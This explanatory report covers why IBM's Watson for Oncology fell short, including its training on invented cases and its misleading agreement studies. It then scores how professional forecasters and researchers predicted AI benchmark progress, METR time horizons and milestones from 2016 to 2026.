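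STAT's reporters watched one of the training sessions, at which three Memorial Sloan Kettering specialists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another doctor pointed out that there was no good evidence for any of the options and wondered whether a treatment without evidence should ever be green, but the group still had to choose colours.

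Memorial Sloan Kettering was open about this. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomized trial. A doctor who sees a rare cancer once a year can benefit from the opinion of someone who has treated hundreds of cases. IBM could have accurately sold Watson for Oncology as a quick way to get Memorial Sloan Kettering's opinion.

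### What buyers believed

Many people misunderstood what Watson offered. An IBM salesperson claimed it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. A surgeon at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients it was "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a hospital group in New Jersey thought Watson's database showed which treatments had worked best around the world. When STAT asked about bias, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

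Watson for Oncology learned from its trainers' treatment preferences rather than from patient outcomes such as survival, so it could not identify when a less favored treatment worked better than the usual one.

Watson for Genomics, which IBM developed with the University of North Carolina, came closer to the popular idea of Watson. It searched thousands of papers for mentions of the mutations in a patient's tumour. The World Economic Forum (2017) described a test on 1,000 cases in which Watson's findings nearly always matched those of a panel of cancer specialists and included something the panel hadn't found in 30% of cases. This was a strength, since no doctor can read that many papers. But Watson was finding treatments that researchers had already written about, and finding an extra option isn't evidence that a patient would do better on it.

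### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson wanted a more ambitious system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, to read patients' records, research data and the medical literature, and to help doctors elsewhere give the same quality of care as MD Anderson's own. According to the technology magazine CIO, the project began with one form of leukaemia in June 2012, then added five more after eight months and lung cancer two years later. MD Anderson extended IBM's contract 12 times.

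MD Anderson spent about $62 million on the project, including almost $40 million on IBM and over $21 million on the consulting firm PwC. In 2016 the hospital switched to a new electronic records system, which the Watson system could not read. IBM ended its support for the pilot that September, and MD Anderson put the project on hold before any doctor had used the system to treat patients.

The University of Texas, which MD Anderson belongs to, audited the project and published the results on 31 January 2017 (Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). The auditors criticized how the hospital had awarded and managed the contracts, but said they had not judged whether the technology worked. The university's chancellor added that nobody could tell whether the contractors had met the goals, because the goals had changed so often and the paperwork was so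 incomplete.

IBM called the project a success. It said the adviser's recommendations had agreed with experts 90% of the time and that the system "likely could have been deployed had MD Anderson chosen to take it forward" (*Forbes*, quoted by Best Practice AI). An IBM executive correctly told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". But the auditors also recorded that IBM had accepted that the system was not ready for use on patients, even in research. IBM's claim that the system could have been deployed is consistent with that record only if IBM meant after a good deal more work.

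Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to extract information from doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand. She found that getting a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Even if Watson had read the records perfectly, it would have had too little data. MD Anderson might have 10,000 lung cancer patients, but dividing them by mutation, stage and earlier treatment leaves only small groups, and Watson had no network of other hospitals to draw on.

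### Invented patients

By September 2017, after nearly six years of work, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer. Just over 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, only two of them in the US. Mark Kris, its lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, admitted that keeping it up to date was a struggle. Trainers had to enter new literature and cases by hand. A single conference presentation had recently changed the treatment guidelines within a week for every patient whose lung cancer had spread to other parts of the body.

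STAT then obtained parts of two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, the deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health, had given in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that most of the patients in the training cases were imaginary. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had made up the cases and specified the right treatment. There were 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were necessary. Meanwhile, IBM implied on its website that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases", and a senior vice president said in 2018 that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patients and results.

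Memorial Sloan Kettering had a reasonable defence of the invented cases. Real patient records may reflect outdated treatment if the standard of care has since changed. Some outside experts agreed that invented cases could work if they were representative. But IBM would have had to check that they were, and a few hundred cases can't include many unusual patients.

Norden's slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the example that STAT described, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries the strongest US drug warning because it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the recommendation came from a test of the system and that the man was not a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm in the slides, and there is no known case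 of Watson's advice injuring a patient. Morris's statement that no patients were harmed goes slightly beyond this evidence. Doctors made the final decisions, and many ignored the product. One at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought it for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

The slides also show that IBM's public statements are poor evidence of what its own experts would have forecast. By mid-2017, some people inside IBM expected much less from the product than the company was promising. Norden told STAT in 2017 that a trial was no more necessary for Watson than for parachutes, but a few months earlier he had warned colleagues that a rigorous study would be "embarrassing at best" and could seriously damage the business.

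### What agreement with doctors can show

Nearly all the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from studies that measured how often its treatment recommendations matched those of cancer specialists for the same patients. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries. At a hospital in Copenhagen it was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. Its doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies.

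Neither number shows whether Watson's advice was good. Let $a$ be the share of patients for whom Watson and the doctors agree. Among the others, let $w$ be the share for whom Watson's choice is better and $d$ the share for whom the doctors' choice is better. If the doctors always followed Watson, the net share of patients who would get a better treatment than before is

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)(w-d)$$

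An agreement study measures only the agreement rate $a$. With 96% agreement, the net gain could be anywhere from minus 4 to 4 patients in 100, and with 33%, anywhere from minus 67 to 67. The most impressive result therefore left Watson the least room to improve treatment. The Danish result doesn't prove that Watson was worse than the Danish doctors, though it would be surprising if the doctors had been wrong about most of their own patients.

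Agreement rates also depended on how studies defined agreement. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), by Somashekhar and colleagues working with a hospital group in India, found 93% agreement between Watson and doctors. It counted a case as agreement if Watson had marked the doctors' choice either green or orange. A tool that lists several acceptable treatments will score well on this measure even if its first choice often differs from the doctors' choice. Norden wrote in slides that the design of IBM's studies "makes negative findings unlikely".

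Agreement also tended to be lower in difficult cases. *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017) reports 80% agreement for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. The 45% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. Specialists often disagree about advanced cancer, so two groups of doctors might agree no more often than that.

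High agreement is useful if the aim is to save specialists time or to replace specialists who aren't there. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson almost every time. They were probably better off relying on Memorial Sloan Kettering's opinion than on their own, even if they lacked some of the recommended drugs. This may have been the best use anyone found for Watson for Oncology, but no one measured what happened to the patients.

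### The end of Watson Health

IBM said STAT's 2018 report was neither accurate nor timely, and that 230 hospitals used IBM's cancer and genomics products. Rometty began to sound more cautious, saying that October that "Healthcare does not change overnight," according to Fudzilla (2018).

According to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021), IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology. The Watson name survived on business software for tasks such as answering routine customer questions. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative. Bloomberg reported a price of more than $1 billion. IBM had spent over $4 billion buying companies for Watson Health.

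Former insiders mostly blamed the choice of task. Saxena, who in 2013 had spoken of novel discoveries, told Lohr that the challenges "turned out to be far more difficult and time-consuming than anticipated". Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had suggested starting with something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but said he was told he "didn't understand".

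### Wrong or early

IBM's defenders can argue that it had the right idea too soon. Watson's main technical problem was understanding text, which computers still did badly in 2019. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as saying that language software was "incredibly better" than five years earlier but "still incredibly worse than humans". In medical documents, it missed ambiguity and subtle clues that a doctor would notice. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, so their record in clinics is a fair test of whether IBM was merely early.

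Much of their work there is paperwork. An AI "scribe" drafts the doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the doctors who had no scribe, and the other made no clear difference. This is useful, but far more modest than the promise that Watson would transform cancer care.

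A tool tested in Kenya came much closer to IBM's idea of a physician's assistant. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI built it to check a clinician's decisions during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and red means the clinician should stop and review a possible safety problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

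Unlike the Watson studies, this one measured whether the tool changed what clinicians did and whether the change was for the better. It was still more a test of decisions than of health, since there was no clear difference in how many patients later felt better. OpenAI helped run the study and has an interest in the result. Penda also had to coach its clinicians to pay attention to the warnings, so a clinic that only switched the tool on might see a smaller benefit.

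The evidence on cancer is thinner. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, Ferber and colleagues (2025) connected the language model GPT-4 to medical search and image analysis tools and gave it 20 fictional but realistic cancer cases. The system reached correct conclusions in 91% of them, but about a quarter of its references to guidelines were inaccurate. Kang had a similar complaint about Watson. The study is small, and it probably understates what current models can do because GPT-4 is several generations old.

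Utah has gone further than IBM ever proposed, though only for simple decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can write a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then check only a sample each week. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Like a level 4 taxi in a small part of one city, the AI acts alone within narrow limits, and the state chose a task in which most mistakes would do little damage.

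| IBM's promise | Watson | Language models by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Read patients' records and medical papers | Struggled with doctors' notes | Mostly met |
| Help doctors choose better treatments | No good evidence | Met in Kenyan primary care, small tests in cancer |
| Bring expert advice to places without specialists | Plausible in Mongolia, not measured | Partly met |
| Find new cancer treatments in patients' data | Not met | Not tested in these studies |

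IBM was wrong about Watson. The company withdrew Watson for Oncology, which was not an early version of today's medical tools, since those use language models that work differently. The broader forecast, that computers would soon help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, looks premature. IBM's physician's assistant went on sale about two years after the date the company suggested in 2011. The delay is about 13 years, based on the Kenyan study, if the assistant must also reduce doctors' errors in a real clinic.

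It is less clear that the promise of new discoveries was wrong only about timing. A language model can read the notes that Chin's team could not process, but only if it has access to them. Finding out which of two treatments works better for a rare kind of lung cancer requires records from many hospitals and a way to account for doctors giving sicker patients different treatments. However well the software reads, hospitals would still have to share those records or run trials.

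## Language models: forecasts that were too slow

Watson struggled with doctors' notes, but within a few years language models could read them. The models improved so fast that they surprised even professional forecasters. Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate, but by 2026 some of the trends they were based on had sped up.

### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for the accuracy of their probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

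| Benchmark | What it contains | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% | About −11 |
| Something Something v2 | Short videos of everyday actions | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Small minus |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Photographs deliberately altered to fool AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Small plus |

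The forecasters gave probability distributions, which they could have made wide enough to allow for surprises, but the results for MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails. The other two results were less extreme. The forecasters were too cautious about language models and slightly too cautious about video, but they expected slightly too much progress on altered images.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google announced a score of 50.3%, from its language model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high, and a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Measuring the error in years avoids this problem. The forecasters expected the record to pass 50% by June 2025, and it did so three years earlier.

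Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have covered the result without this limit. For MATH, he thought removing it would very likely have made no difference. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026, with no limit on the width. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50.3% that year, four years after Minerva.

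The best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had made a similarly large jump, from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A low score on a benchmark that almost no one has worked on may reflect only a lack of effort.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June and did much better. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his distribution, and the MMLU record was somewhat above the middle of his distribution for that benchmark. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH this time but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

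Neither form of continuity forecast would have worked well on MATH that year. Assuming the score would stay at 50.3% gave a forecast 19 points too low. Assuming it would rise by another 43 points, as it had the year before, gave about 94%, which was 24 points too high. Forecasters who took a sudden jump for the new normal rate would have overshot on ImageNet after 2012 too.

### A gold medal at 2.3%

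The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

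| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. By late 2026, AI was proving famous open conjectures. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, so both groups were badly wrong.

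An event with a probability of 2.3% should still happen about one time in 43, so a single surprise proves little, but four are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 using the experts'. The outcomes were not independent, because a better language model does better on all of these tests. But even if they always occurred together, the chance of all four would have been no higher than the lowest figure in each column.

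Superforecasters may have done worse than experts partly because many of them apparently did not know that Minerva had just reached 50.3% on MATH. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, they gave only about a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why both groups underestimated AI.

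### Why simple rules did so well

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians of the participants' forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

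The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because of the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that 19 of 20 questions are about disasters that never happen and one is about an AI achievement that does. A rule that gives 0% to everything is as wrong as possible about AI, but its average Brier score is only 0.05. A forecaster who gives each disaster 20% and the AI achievement 25% scores 0.066. The rule scores better because the forecaster's small errors on the 19 disasters add up to more than the forecaster's advantage on the AI question.

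Predicting no change would have failed on every AI question in the table, since scores rose and an AI did reach gold. The tournament is good evidence for assuming no change in forecasts about the use of nuclear weapons, but it would be a mistake to apply that result to language models.

### Better forecasts for 2025

In an online survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later reviewed their answers. RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the performance of the code a model is given at the start and 1 is that of human experts. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced shortly after the survey opened.

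| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | Problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
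| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points in either direction. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30. The forecasters also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Across the five benchmarks, their 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average.

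The Cybench forecast was the clear failure. Epoch AI read the reasons that some forecasters gave and concluded that many had assumed the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hide high scores because an AI that is good at hacking would attract unwelcome attention. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

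The median forecast for FrontierMath looks accurate because it combines two opposite errors. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement, when the record was 2%, were about 30% too low. After the announcement, the median was about 10% too high.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even so, someone who knew the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Unlike with robotaxis, deployment was faster than forecast. However, forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

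Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised them in three areas, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. The 30% forecast was for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, where many people had not expected models to help beginners much.

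These were different people from the 2022 forecasters, so their results are not clear evidence that forecasters had learned from 2022. The survey's organizers had recruited them mostly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of them thought that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group was unlikely to underestimate progress as the superforecasters had. Within the group, however, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

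### When the trend itself gets steeper

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. A forecaster who extended the trend for 20 months, to November 2026, would have predicted a horizon of $2^{20/7}$ hours, or about 7 hours.

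*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR, reported an actual figure of up to 27 hours. The old trend would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, so the forecast was 13 months too late. A forecast of no change would have done much worse, since it predicted one hour. The comparison is rough because METR now uses new and harder tasks.

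The forecast fell short because the doubling time had shrunk. The first three rows below come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
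| As of November 2026 | About 110 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |

If the doubling time keeps falling, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will be too low, even though it already has the horizon growing by more hours every year.

The steepening was hard to recognize while it was happening. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster, and noted that there had been no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once a sizable share of spending on computing goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

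In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might be steeper. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that horizons would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

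So far, the January forecast looks better than the correction. A horizon of 27 hours in November that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 35 hours by New Year, within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40. The February estimate that prompted the change was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and models were already solving most of them. Correcting an underestimate can produce an overestimate, but the tasks have changed since then, so it is impossible to be sure which forecast was closer.

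Task length may also be a poor scale for measuring acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025. If anything, it suggests that the earlier growth looked faster than it was.

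### Has progress sped up in 2026?

In November 2026 a different kind of measurement showed an even sharper break. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, and one that gives every correct piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is $e^L$, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

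OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A forecaster who fitted a line to the data up to January 2026, which covered over three years of steady progress, would have predicted far too small a fall.

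The break may come from one company catching up with its own plans. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, loss will soon fall more slowly again, and anyone who extrapolates from the 2026 trend will predict too much progress.

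Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indices of AI capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast.

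The evidence on Anthropic is more modest. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's progress on its own benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also reports that METR thought AI probably caused much of the gain by helping with research, but had no decisive evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these findings.

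*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, for the same reason, but Anthropic did so later. The pace of the best models overall would then have doubled only once, and there would be no reason to expect it to keep doubling.

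That fits fairly well with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy. A fourth measure showed no speed-up, although there was too little early data to rule one out. Trend forecasts may therefore be too low for tasks with checkable answers and about right for others.

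However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Tasks inside AI companies also look harder than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The METR estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam converted one index into another to get these estimates, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the conversion is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone who correctly predicts METR's next figure may still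 greatly overestimate what AI can do in everyday work.

Google also acknowledges in its report that Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, and attributes this to more computing power and investment in the organization. The cause matters for the debate about whether AI is speeding up its own development, but the trend forecast was too low whether the extra progress came from AI or from a larger budget.

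## Forecasters scored on many kinds of AI at once

Most of the predictions described so far are memorable because of how they turned out. People quote Musk and Hinton because they were wrong, and Hypermind's forecast for MATH stands out because it was so far off. Predictions chosen this way can't show how well people forecast AI in general. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a long list that covers several fields and was fixed in advance, so that nobody can pick out the hits or misses afterwards.

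Three such lists date from 2016 to 2018. They come from hundreds of machine learning researchers, from the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks, and from a policy researcher who was fairly optimistic about AI.

### What researchers expected in 2016

For the AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They sent the invitations in May and June 2016, and 352 researchers replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which should have limited any bias toward people with strong views on AI. The researchers who replied differed only slightly from a sample of those who didn't.

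Each researcher saw a random four of the survey's 32 milestones, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. One group estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other group estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years.

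The researchers also gave dates for whole occupations, expecting AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. (A table in the paper's appendix makes surgery look like the easier job to automate, apparently because two of its rows are swapped.) The truck date is still in the future, but it was more cautious than companies' promises at the time. Less than two months after the survey closed, Ford announced a high-volume level 4 car for 2021.

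### Nine expected, ten met

Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 milestones in February 2023, using the first group's answers. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved six and a half years after the survey with the forecasts for five and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met, and he judged that ten had been. He was 90% confident that the number actually met was between 7 and 15.

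To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which the researchers had given a date, or up to 10% for the slowest milestones. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, for example, he counted it as 10%. His table of milestones gives these totals:

| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Met by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
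|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers beat that, but a much lazier forecaster would have done almost as well as they did. Suppose someone knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones were likely to arrive, and gave every one of them a 28% chance. The score would have been

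$$\frac{10 \times (1-0.28)^2 + 22 \times 0.28^2}{32} \approx 0.216$$

The researchers were nearly right about how many milestones would be reached, but showed little skill in predicting which ones. Four of the eight milestones they gave at least an even chance had been reached, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones and got a much worse score of 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible reassignments is 0.27. With only 32 milestones, the gap between that average and the researchers' score of 0.21 could still be luck.

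Levermore points out that his rounding penalizes the researchers for giving only three dates per milestone. But drawing straight lines between their dates instead doesn't help them. The resulting probabilities at five and a half years score 0.216, the same as the flat forecast. This method raises the forecasts for several milestones that AI reached. But it also raises the forecast probability that AI would beat the best people at Angry Birds, a simple mobile game, from 50% to about 80%, and he judged that AI had not done so.

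He also checked whether the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. If they had forecast that every milestone would take 1.5 times as long, their score would have been about 0.27, and if they had shortened the waits by the same factor, it would have been 0.29. Without the rounding, these scores are 0.23 and 0.25, which are closer to the score for the original dates, but the original dates still do best.

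These scores depend heavily on a few judgements. An earlier version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gave the researchers a score of 0.19. He then changed his mind about two milestones, StarCraft and whether AI can explain its moves in a game. The researchers' rounded forecast for StarCraft was 50%, so that change didn't affect the score. Their forecast for explaining moves was 10%, and counting it as met added 0.025 to their score, about seven times their lead over the flat forecast.

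The pattern in the misses is more reliable than the score. Of the four milestones that were forecast as likely but had not arrived, three involved games and one involved folding laundry. Of the six that arrived despite a forecast of 10%, five involved language or code, such as writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Levermore likewise concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

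### Ten years after the survey

The first group's median answer was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 milestones, and those ten years ended in mid-2026. For 15 of the 28, it was exactly ten years, so many people may simply have chosen a round number.

Adding up the second group's probabilities gives an expected total of 13 of the 32 milestones met by mid-2026. The same sum for the first group, again with straight lines between the dates, gives 18 or 19. The table shows the status of the 28.

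| Status in early December 2026 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Met by February 2023, according to Levermore (10) | Group pictures of unfamiliar objects; show a filmed scene from a new angle; transcribe speech; sort very long lists; write simple Python code; answer factual questions; answer open-ended questions; answer questions with no definite answer; explain moves in a game; win at poker |
| Met since (2) | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person; write a high-school history essay that gets high marks |
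| Not met (2) | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee; assemble any LEGO set |
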